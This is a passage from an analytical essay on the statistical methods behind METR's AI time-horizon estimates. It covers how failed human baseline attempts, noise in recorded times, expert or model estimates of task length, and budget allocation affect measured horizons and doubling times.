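Those 6 hours are an ordinary mean and METR's 2 hours are a geometric mean, so the two figures are not comparable. The geometric mean of an exponential distribution is its ordinary mean multiplied by e^(−0.577), or about 0.56, which converts the 6 hours to 3.4.

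The exponential model fits this kind of work poorly. It predicts that 15% of people would finish a task like this in the first hour, when many would still be reading the code. A log-normal model is more realistic, and with the spread that METR has measured between people's times, it gives an estimate of 3.6 hours. The two models give nearly the same estimate in this example, and including the failures affects the result much more than the choice of model does.

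### METR's reasons for dropping failures

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons. METR typically has about four attempts per task, and would need many more to estimate how the chance of success rises with time spent. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes do not apply to models, such as boredom, a lack of expertise or the chance to earn more on other tasks.

Four attempts are far too few to draw a separate curve for each task from its own data, but evaluators could still get one by assuming that times are equally spread out on every task and estimating that spread from all the data together. Each task would then need only one number of its own, as it does now.

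Only some failed attempts help estimate how long a task takes. If a phone call ends an attempt after three hours, the person still needed more than three hours, and survival analysis can use that fact without attributing the interruption to the task. Someone who lacked the necessary expertise should not have been given the task, so their hours are weak evidence of how long a suitable person would need.

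### Why giving up is different from running out of time

Survival analysis usually assumes that people who stop at a given moment have the same prospects as those who keep going. Emil's attempt meets this assumption because METR set the eight-hour limit before he started. Dana chose when to stop, and may have quit because she was making no progress.

Under the exponential model, Dana would have needed another six hours on average. The recorded data don't show how much longer she actually needed. The five people's results would imply a task length of 2.6 hours if she needed another half hour, and 5.3 hours if she needed another 20 hours.

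| Why the attempt ended | Treatment | Likely error if treated as censored |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit | Censored | None |
| An unrelated interruption | Censored | None |
| A better-paid task | Censored, with caution | Too short, because slow people have more reason to leave |
| The person was stuck | Censored, with caution | Too short, perhaps by a lot |
| A wrong answer | Censored at submission, with caution | Either direction, because the person may have been close or far off |
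| The person lacked the expertise | Leave out | Too long |

METR could apply these rules if reviewers recorded why each attempt failed. Without those reasons, evaluators can still report a range. Here the lower end could be 2 hours, which counts only successful attempts, and the upper end could assume that everyone who gave up would have needed several times as long again to finish.

Estimating a length is harder for a task that nobody solves. If three people each stop after eight hours, the exponential model has 24 hours of work and no successes, so its best estimate of the mean is infinite. The model can give only a lower limit, which here is a mean of at least 8 hours with 95% confidence.

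### How much shorter the tasks look

Counting only successful attempts has a larger effect on longer tasks. An eight-hour limit cuts off almost nobody on a one-hour task, but it cuts off most people on a 16-hour task, and the few who finish are unusually fast.

The following table assumes that everyone works until they succeed or reach eight hours, and that people's times are log-normal with a log standard deviation of 0.78. The true length is the geometric mean of the times people would take if everyone could finish.

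| True length | People who succeed within eight hours | Length calculated from the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | over 99% | 1.0 h |
| 2 h | 96% | 1.9 h |
| 4 h | 81% | 3.1 h |
| 8 h | 50% | 4.3 h |
| 16 h | 19% | 5.2 h |

An agent that advanced from one-hour to 16-hour tasks would have doubled its horizon four times, but by these recorded lengths it would appear to have done so only 2.4 times. Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in the lengths of their longer tasks and acknowledge that they may be underestimating both the models and the pace of improvement.

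METR's real data are probably less compressed than the table suggests. Researchers estimated the lengths of many long tasks, and a time limit doesn't cut off estimates. A strict limit would also make the successful times on eight-hour tasks about 40% less spread out on a log scale, because it would remove the slow half. But METR found no clear change in spread from task to task when it analyzed the noise in its baselines, though few long tasks have several successes to compare.

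### Noise in the recorded times

Alexander Barry did that analysis in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). Barry treated the time of each successful attempt as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used tasks with several successes to estimate how large that factor usually is.

The natural logarithm of the factor between a single attempt's time and the true task length has a standard deviation of 0.78. About 80% of single attempts therefore fall within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or 2.7, of the true length. Barry rounds this factor to 3. The typical error is a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.3 in earlier examples. Researchers' estimates are noisier, with 80% falling within a factor of 4.

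With n independent successes, the error in the log of their geometric mean has a standard deviation of 0.78/√n. Going from one success to three reduces this from 0.78 to 0.45 and narrows the 80% range from a factor of 2.7 either way to a factor of 1.8. METR's 2 hours for the example task could therefore easily be anything from 1.1 to 3.6 hours, before any allowance for Dana and Emil. A fourth success would narrow the factor only to about 1.65.

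The spread of 0.78 also explains why the ordinary mean is about 25% longer than the geometric mean. If times are log-normal with this spread, the expected gap is 22% with three successes per task and 26% with four.

Like the task lengths, Barry's estimate uses only successful attempts. It leaves out people who were too slow to finish, so the full spread is probably larger.

### What noise does to the strongest models

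Random errors in task length cancel out less for an agent near the top of the range than for one in the middle. Suppose ten tasks all truly take eight hours, and METR has one successful time for each. The longest recorded time would typically be around 27 hours. An agent that can do eight-hour tasks would probably pass this one too, and would get credit for a task recorded at more than three times its true length. There are no tasks that truly take 27 hours, so METR can't see where the agent starts to fail.

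Noise also makes an agent's success rate seem to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, because tasks with the same recorded length include easier and harder ones. A flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and noise reduces its slope β from 1 to 0.8, its 80% horizon drops from 15 minutes to under 11.

Barry estimated the size of these effects with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). Researchers can't remove the noise from the human times, so Barry added random errors of various sizes to the task lengths, recalculated the horizons 200 times at each size, and extended the resulting trend back to zero noise.

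Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that analysis, had a measured 50% horizon of 12 hours. Under the fitted trend, doubling the noise variance would multiply its horizon by about 1.57. Dividing the 12 hours by the same factor gives a noise-free estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes.

The extrapolation is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase, which implies that the true correction could be anything from nothing to a 60% reduction. Barry's rough average for Claude Opus 4.6 is a 25–40% reduction. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon.

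The size of the correction also depends on the curve that the researcher fits:

| Curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, with a separate slope for each model | 12 h | 7 h 38 min |
| The same curve, with one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| A Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min |

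The correction brings the horizons from nearly four hours apart to within about an hour of each other. The version with one slope for all models also best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. That is a good reason to doubt the 12-hour figure, even if one doesn't trust the extrapolation.

A simpler check is to cap every task length at eight hours, which lowers recent models' horizons by 10–15%. Barry thinks several tasks do take at least that long. The cap cannot correct a two-hour task that METR has recorded as six hours, so it removes only part of the error.

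Barry's correction suggests that errors in the human times tend to make 80% horizons too short, perhaps by around 20%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. That variation would remain even if METR had measured every time perfectly. Because these corrections are so far apart, 80% horizons deserve much less trust than 50% horizons.

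Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of this. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high scores on RE-Bench. METR set the length of the RE-Bench tasks at eight hours, so the result depends heavily on a few fixed lengths and pass marks.

Measurement has since become more difficult, according to METR's November 20 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

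### Including failures and noise together

Barry left failed attempts for later work because including them would have required rebuilding the model. On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that accounts for three neglected sources of uncertainty in the horizons: failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the rough estimates for tasks that nobody solved.

| Change to METR's analysis | Effect on horizons |
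|---|---|
| Count failed attempts | 28–47% longer |
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3 |

Counting failures adds between a third and just over half of a doubling. This is a smaller increase than in the example, where counting failures made the task about 70% longer. One reason is that a failure cannot change the length of a RE-Bench task.

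Witkin was right that METR's confidence intervals leave out the error in the human times, but including it makes them only 14% wider, which is surprisingly little given how noisy those times are. If the errors are independent and additive, this means that the human times contribute about 30% as much variance as the sources METR already includes. Having only a couple of hundred tasks is a larger problem, and better timing would not solve it.

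The factor of 2.3 reflects a different kind of error, which more attempts by similar people would not reduce. It corresponds to a pool whose typical member is either slower or faster than about 84% of the relevant professionals. Such a pool would be badly skewed, so 2.3 is better read as a pessimistic case than as the likely error. No statistical analysis of METR's own baseliners can show how their speed compares with that of engineers in general.

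The doubling time still changed by less than 10%, or under about three weeks if METR's horizons double every seven months. It could change more if stronger people got the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether they did.

Correcting for failures lengthens the horizons, while correcting for noise shortens those of the strongest models. If both sets of figures applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and the corrections could be multiplied together, its 12-hour horizon would become about 9 to 13 hours. The two corrections could largely cancel, though nobody has estimated them together for that model. Applying only one could give a figure further from the truth than METR's original.

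Noise barely affected the horizons of older models, so the corrections do not cancel in the same way for them. Lowering only the newest model's horizon by 25–40% removes between 0.4 and 0.7 of a doubling. Moss calculates a doubling time of about four months from METR's later data, so this is roughly two to three months of apparent progress. A shift of that size barely changes the long-run trend, but it could undermine a claim that progress sped up in the last half year.

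Even an accurate trend for the past does not determine what will happen next. Moss fitted four reasonable models to METR's data. They matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### From human time to difficulty for AI

Even exact task lengths would be an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using METR's figures for human time.

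They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which can rise steeply in some places and stay nearly level in others:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task length, α is the model's ability, and β and f are the same for all models. If f is a straight line, doubling the human time always has the same effect. The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A tenfold gain in task length within that range therefore takes much less improvement in ability than a gain from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

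In the flat region, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. A model whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes may be only slightly more likely to succeed at any given task. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

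The flexible curves predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. The advantage came largely from models in that middle range, and the results for most individual models were too uncertain to show a difference.

Noise in the human times probably does not explain the flat stretch. If true lengths were spread evenly on a log scale between 2 and 30 minutes and each task had four successes, noise of the size Barry measured would reduce the slope there by only about a fifth. Time spent on instructions is a more plausible cause. It takes up so much of a short task that the recorded time may depend as much on how the instructions are written as on how hard the problem is. Nguyen and Fithian assume the human times are accurate and do not test whether instructions cause the flat stretch.

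Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability α directly. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's graph therefore seems to rank and space models well by ability, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The time a task takes humans also leaves much unexplained about whether a model will complete it. If this time determined a model's chance of success as METR's formula implies, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. On most tasks, a given model either consistently passes or consistently fails, for reasons that task length does not capture.

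### The direction of each bias

The table shows the direction of the main biases, including those from recruitment, pay and AI use. A bias that makes tasks look too short makes agents look weaker. The last column assumes everything else stays the same.

| Source of bias | Effect on the human baseline | Agents look | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only successful attempts | Tasks too short, especially long ones | Weaker | Slower |
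| Noise in task lengths | Longest recorded tasks too long | Stronger at the top of the range | Faster recently |
| Baseliners without context, compared with insiders | Tasks too long, especially short ones | Stronger | Slower |
| Baseliners more able than typical professionals | Tasks too short | Weaker | Unchanged if the gap is constant |
| Stronger baseliners on longer tasks | Long tasks too short | Weaker | Slower |
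| Generalists on specialized long tasks | Long tasks too long | Stronger | Faster |
| AI help on tasks with a target score | Tasks too short, especially short ones | Weaker | Faster if the tools stay the same |
| AI help on tasks with a fixed time | Pass mark too high | Weaker | Unclear |
| Baseliners out of practice without AI | Tasks too long | Stronger | Unclear |
| Quick guesses that turn out to be right | Tasks too short | Weaker | Unclear |
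| Stretching the work for hourly pay | Tasks too long | Stronger | Unclear |
| Time spent on instructions and submission | Short tasks too long | Stronger on short tasks | Slower |
| Excluding fast attempts as suspicious | Tasks too long | Stronger | Unclear |

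## When tasks are too long or costly to test on people

Most of METR's longest tasks have no measured human completion time. In January 2026 METR released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the suite in the 2025 study, but fewer of them have measured times.

| | 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
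| Tasks with an estimated length | 21 (12%) | about 66 (29%) |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those with measured times | 6 (43%) | 5 (16%) |

The 29% figure comes from Nguyen and Fithian, and the figures for long tasks come from METR. Together, these figures imply that METR estimated the length of 84% of the long tasks but only about 20% of the shorter ones.

Even the five measured tasks may lack actual completion times. Alexander Barry of METR counts five RE-Bench problems in the same suite, and METR decided in advance to set their length at eight hours. If these are the five, METR has no completion times for tasks of eight hours or more. That would be unsurprising, since it paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task.

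Adding long tasks made METR's results look more precise. The upper confidence bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its measured horizon to 2.3 times. But METR calculates its intervals as if every task length were exact, including the estimated ones, so the true uncertainty shrank by less.

Estimates of how long tasks take people mattered less when agents failed nearly all the long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a measured horizon of about 12 hours, which is in the range where METR has mostly estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the long tasks are few and more often have "guesstimated" times. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

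The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks with much longer estimated times and others that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America. In one open-ended task, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR researchers score it. They judged none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Scoring against a bar doesn't require timing a person on the task, but the result depends on the judges' standards and can't be converted into hours. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A direct human comparison is practical for that task if each argument takes only minutes to score.

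### What real attempts would cost

Suppose METR wanted two attempts at each of 50 new tasks, and the attempts averaged 32 hours. They would take 3,200 hours in total, about a quarter more than all the human work in the 2025 study. On the terms METR advertised in early 2025, hourly pay would come to $320,000, and bonuses would raise the total to $640,000 if everyone succeeded.

In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the 2025 study's authors wrote that METR had by then spent over $150,000 on baselines, not including the bounty for new tasks or the baselining infrastructure. Spread over the study's 2,529 hours, $150,000 is about $59 an hour, compared with $200 in the new plan. The pay increase METR mentioned in its advertisement could explain part of the difference.

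Two attempts don't guarantee two completion times. The following table assumes that people who fail also work for 32 hours. If both people fail at a task, METR's terms still let them split its $3,200 speed bonus, which over 50 tasks adds $160,000 to the $320,000 in hourly pay:

| Plan for 50 tasks | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts per task, and everyone fails | 3,200 | $480,000 |
| Two attempts per task, and everyone succeeds | 3,200 | $640,000 |
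| Two successes per task, if half of attempts succeed | 6,400 | $960,000 |
| Two successes per task, if one in six succeeds | 19,200 | $2.24 million |

If METR's fitted human curve extends to 32-hour tasks, people would succeed at one in six of them. The rate would probably be higher if METR paid people for as long as they needed, because the old eight-hour limit caused many of the failures on long tasks. But specialists may also want more than $100 an hour.

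The 3,200 hours of work would also take five months if forty contractors each worked 16 hours a month. If agents' horizons double every four months, they would more than double before the last attempt ended. METR could hire more people, but each person would still have to find four full working days to spend on the same problem, without AI tools.

METR's *Bounty*, a call for people to contribute hard tasks, defines a suitable task as one that would cost $1,000, and ideally over $5,000, to have a contractor complete. The contractor is a decent engineer who knows the programming language but not the codebase and earns $100 to $200 an hour, so $5,000 buys 25 to 50 hours of work. METR can therefore afford fewer human attempts at the tasks it most wants.

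### Expert estimates

When METR has no successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. Barry tested these estimates on tasks that also had successful attempts. The researchers had made their estimates before seeing how long the attempts took. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the length Barry inferred from the attempts, so a task estimated at 32 hours could take anywhere from 8 to 128 hours.

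Experts' time estimates are noisy, but so are single attempts. If all the errors are independent, the average of two experts' estimates is slightly more reliable than one successful attempt. An expert who spends an hour on an estimate costs perhaps $100, while one successful 32-hour attempt costs up to $8,000 on METR's terms. In practice, two experts' errors are rarely independent, because both read the same task description and may overlook the same bug that will delay everyone by a day.

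Once METR has a measured time for a task, it could also average that time with the estimate instead of discarding the estimate. Using Barry's figures for the errors in each, the best weighted average of their logarithms gives a single attempt about 64% of the weight and the estimate 36%.

| Evidence about a task's length | 80% of results fall within a factor of |
|---|---|
| Estimate only | 3.8 |
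| One success only | 2.7 |
| Estimate and one success | 2.2 |
| Estimate and two successes | 1.9 |

Barry's comparison covers only tasks that someone finished. It provides little evidence about 30-hour tasks, where experts have less experience and a wrong assumption about the approach can change their estimate by days. The times from successful attempts at long tasks are also too short, so a researcher who correctly estimated eight hours could appear to have overestimated.

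METR can improve experts' time estimates by telling them how accurate their earlier ones were. An expert who learns that their estimates for 20 tasks with known times were 50% too high on average can correct for this on the next task. Asking experts for a range and a list of steps would also help a reviewer see whether two experts disagree about the amount of work or about what the task requires.

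### Times from test runs

Someone usually tries out a new task before METR uses it, and the hours that person reports can serve as an estimate of how long the task takes. These test runs are imperfect baselines because METR's testers may use AI, get hints or stop after making a plan. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* raises another problem.

The post is by someone who contributed one task to HCAST. METR required contributors to recruit and manage their own testers, and both the contributor and the tester earned more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner completed the task, so the tester's hours became METR's main evidence of its length. The contributor reports being completely honest and trusts the tester's integrity, but still found the incentive to exaggerate or lie disturbing.

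METR had reason to pay more for longer tasks, because it needed them and they were harder to make. But paying by reported hours also pays more when a tester is slow or remembers the work as taking longer than it did, and the person who checks the task works for someone who earns more if the reported hours are high. Bonuses for baseliners mostly affect how people work, while this arrangement could raise the reported hours even if everyone worked the same way.

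The recorded lengths also look wrong. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version, so an agent that could do only the easy version would have received credit for the longer task. Pay alone can't explain the reversed order, and METR's own adjustments could have caused the error. A simple check that plainly easier versions of a task aren't recorded as longer than harder ones would have caught it.

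METR's replies dealt mainly with the post's statistics and did not address the pay incentive. One author wrote that METR had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to make. The same author wished every task had a baseline but expected METR to change how it argues that AI systems are safe before that happened. Another reply ranked METR's claims from highest to lowest confidence: the existence of an exponential trend, the doubling time, the exact horizons, and the extension to real software work. By that ranking, the estimates mainly weaken one of the claims METR is less confident in.

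The contributor's own reanalysis supported METR's trend. Leaving out the estimated tasks barely changed the forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks before 2030. The contributor suggested that either METR had corrected the bias in its estimates well, or the estimated tasks were so hard that agents failed them whatever their recorded length. The contributor also warned that the errors in the estimates might not stay negligible for the following year's agents. If the tasks' difficulty was the reason, the errors are no longer negligible, because the strongest agents now pass many of the long tasks.

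In a comment, the contributor described how the two sources of error could combine to exaggerate progress. Measured times come mostly from easier tasks and are probably too short, while estimates come mostly from harder tasks and may be too long. An agent that moves from the easier tasks to the harder ones would then appear to improve faster than it did. If measured times were 20% too short and estimates 50% too long, a real eightfold gain would look like a 15-fold gain, or almost one extra doubling.

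METR could remove the incentive by choosing the tester itself and paying an hourly rate for recorded hours. The contributor's fee could depend on the task length that METR sets after reviewing the recording, or on the task's quality. If METR has to rely on reported hours, it could at least keep them separate from pay, as *ABC-Bench* did.

### Records of real projects

Companies already pay people to work for weeks on single projects, and some record the hours. A consultancy's time sheets might show that one engineer spent 60 hours on a data pipeline in 2021. If evaluators can turn that project into a task, they have a human completion time without paying anyone to repeat the work.

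Engineers had little help from AI in 2021, so the hours recorded then are close to the unaided times that evaluators now struggle to collect. More recent records are harder to interpret because many developers now use agents to work on several tasks at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes.

The main difficulty is that the engineer and the agent probably did different jobs. The engineer may have attended meetings, waited for a client to answer, and changed direction when the client did. The evaluators have to subtract this time from the total. They also have to write a description precise enough for an agent to follow, and it will answer questions that took the engineer hours to settle. For both reasons, the recorded time is longer than the task as written would take.

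Insiders' familiarity with their own code has the opposite effect, since it shortens their completion times, but it probably matters less on long projects than on small fixes. If a project takes an insider 60 hours, a newcomer who first spends six hours learning the codebase takes 10% longer.

Calendar dates are much weaker evidence of working time than time sheets. If the first change to a repository came on a Monday and the last on the Friday of the following week, the developer may have worked anywhere from 8 to 80 hours. Evaluators also never see records of abandoned projects, so successful projects are overrepresented here too. If the finished code is public, models may have trained on it, so private projects are safer, though their owners must agree to their use.

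### Adding up the parts

Evaluators can split a 32-hour task into eight parts of about four hours, have a different person do each one, and add up the times. This makes recruiting much easier, because many more engineers can spare an afternoon than four days. Fewer attempts would also fail. With an eight-hour limit and the usual variation in how long people take, 81% would finish a four-hour part in time, compared with about 4% for the whole task.

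The total time across the parts also varies less than one person's time on the whole task, because fast and slow people partly cancel out. With one successful attempt per part, 80% of totals would fall within a factor of about 1.5 of their typical value, compared with a factor of 2.7 for one person doing the whole task. Both approaches take a similar number of human hours.

However, adding the times gives too high a total. If people's times are log-normal with a log standard deviation of 0.78, their ordinary mean is 36% above their geometric mean. A sum of parts done by different people tends toward the ordinary mean, so the eight parts would add up to about 43 hours on average, whereas METR's method, which uses the geometric mean, would give 32 hours for people who did the whole task. Evaluators can correct the total by dividing it by 1.36.

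Splitting a task among several people causes other errors that are harder to correct. Each new person has to read the instructions and learn the existing code. If that takes 45 minutes, eight people spend six hours on it in total, while one person doing the whole task would spend only 45 minutes. But the split also makes the work easier, because it gives people the plan. Someone who does the whole task may choose a bad design on the first day and not discover the problem until the third, while people who each do one part start from a correct version of everything before it. They also never have to find bugs caused by their own mistakes in earlier parts.

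Estimating the time for a whole task by timing parts of it suits work that divides naturally. If the task is to convert 40 similar files, for example, evaluators could time five and multiply by eight. The method works poorly for research problems, where choosing the steps is most of the difficulty. To measure the error, evaluators could have a few people do an eight-hour task whole and others do it in parts, then compare the results.

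### Estimates by language models

Language models can estimate thousands of task lengths for very little money. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used them for a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks because its author could not afford to pay people. Four models estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores on each task. Each model received a detailed task description, the researcher's assumed skills and tools, and examples of AI-written code that had reached various scores.

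The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author also made estimates for three of the tasks before seeing the models' answers. These were about a third of the models' estimates for the lowest score and about an eighth for the highest. One reason the author gives is that a person with weeks to spare can find unconventional solutions, such as labeling data by hand.

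With the models' estimates of human time, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times the figure METR found on its own tasks. Adjusting to the author's estimates reduced the horizons by a factor of 3 to 8, which brought them close to METR's. The author thinks the agreement is probably a coincidence. The doubling time changed much less, from 4.8 months to 5.7. Both versions rely on estimates of human time rather than measurements.

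The code examples could also make the method partly circular, because they came from AI models' attempts. Estimators had no example for any score that no model had reached, and the instructions called for a very long time if a score looked impossible. Estimators may have given longer human times where AI had failed, even for tasks that a person would not have found especially hard. Human time would then appear to predict AI performance better than it does. Evaluators can avoid this by showing estimators a human solution or no solution.

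METR could test whether a model can estimate how long tasks take people, using the roughly 160 tasks for which it has measured times. It could check whether 80% of the model's estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the measured times, as its researchers' estimates did. The model must not have been able to see those times in training. A good result on one-hour tasks would not show that the model can estimate a 50-hour task, but it would justify using the model as one of several estimators. Evaluators could also recheck the estimates on which the model and an expert differ widely.

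### Deciding which tasks deserve real attempts

The best use of a limited budget depends on how much an error in a task's length changes the result and how much it costs to reduce that error. The longest tasks are therefore not always the best ones to spend it on, even though their lengths are the least certain.

In METR's formula with a fixed slope β and equal weights, the influence of task j on an agent's horizon is

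p_j(1 − p_j) / Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

where p_j is the agent's predicted chance of success on that task and the sum covers all tasks. If a task's influence is 0.05 and its true length is twice the recorded one, correcting it raises the horizon by about 3.5%. Influence is greatest when p is 50%, so the most important tasks are about as long as the horizon.

The next table applies this to an agent with a horizon of 12 hours and β = 1, assuming that every task has an equally uncertain estimate and that people are equally likely to finish each one. The last column shows how much an hour of human work reduces the uncertainty in the horizon (its variance on a log scale).

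| Task length | Agent's chance of success | Influence, relative to a 12-hour task | Uncertainty removed per hour of human work, relative to a 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 92% | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 4 h | 75% | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| 12 h | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 32 h | 27% | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 100 h | 11% | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Tasks about a third as long as the agent's horizon give the best value. A flatter slope makes the best length even shorter, as does the lower human success rate on long tasks. METR's 32-hour tasks would be the best value for an agent with a horizon of about 96 hours. Since attempts take months to collect, evaluators should choose task lengths based on the horizon they expect agents to have when the results are ready.

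Spreading attempts across tasks is also better than repeating them. If evaluators combine each measured time with the existing estimate, the first success at a task removes more than four times as much uncertainty as the second. One attempt at each of 50 tasks is therefore a much better start than two attempts at each of 25.

This ranking would leave the longest tasks almost entirely to estimates, and it relies on the errors in those estimates being independent. If experts overestimate all long tasks by a factor of two, the errors won't cancel, and measuring the four-hour tasks won't reveal the bias. Evaluators need some attempts at long tasks to check for this. With ten successes on ten different tasks, they could measure the experts' average error, typically to within a factor of 1.5, which is enough to reveal a threefold bias but not a 30% one. For 32-hour tasks, ten attempts would cost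 METR up to $80,000.

A workable rule is:

1. Get at least two independent estimates for every task, and use their average.
2. Recalculate the horizons with each estimated length four times shorter and then four times longer. Leave the task as an estimate if the horizons hardly change.
3. Rank the remaining tasks by the square of that change, multiplied by the chance that a suitable person will finish and divided by the cost of an attempt. Buy one attempt at each, starting from the top.
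4. Reserve perhaps a third of the budget for long tasks drawn at random. Pay people for as long as the work takes, and count failures as censored attempts.
5. If the random sample shows a consistent error, correct all the long estimates by that factor and repeat the ranking.
6. Buy a second attempt only where the first failed, or where its time differs from the estimate by more than a factor of about 5.

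The random draw matters because evaluators would otherwise tend to choose long tasks they expect someone to finish, and experts probably find those easiest to estimate. The threshold of 5 in the last step is a matter of judgment. With errors as large as Barry's, about a fifth of first attempts would exceed it by chance.
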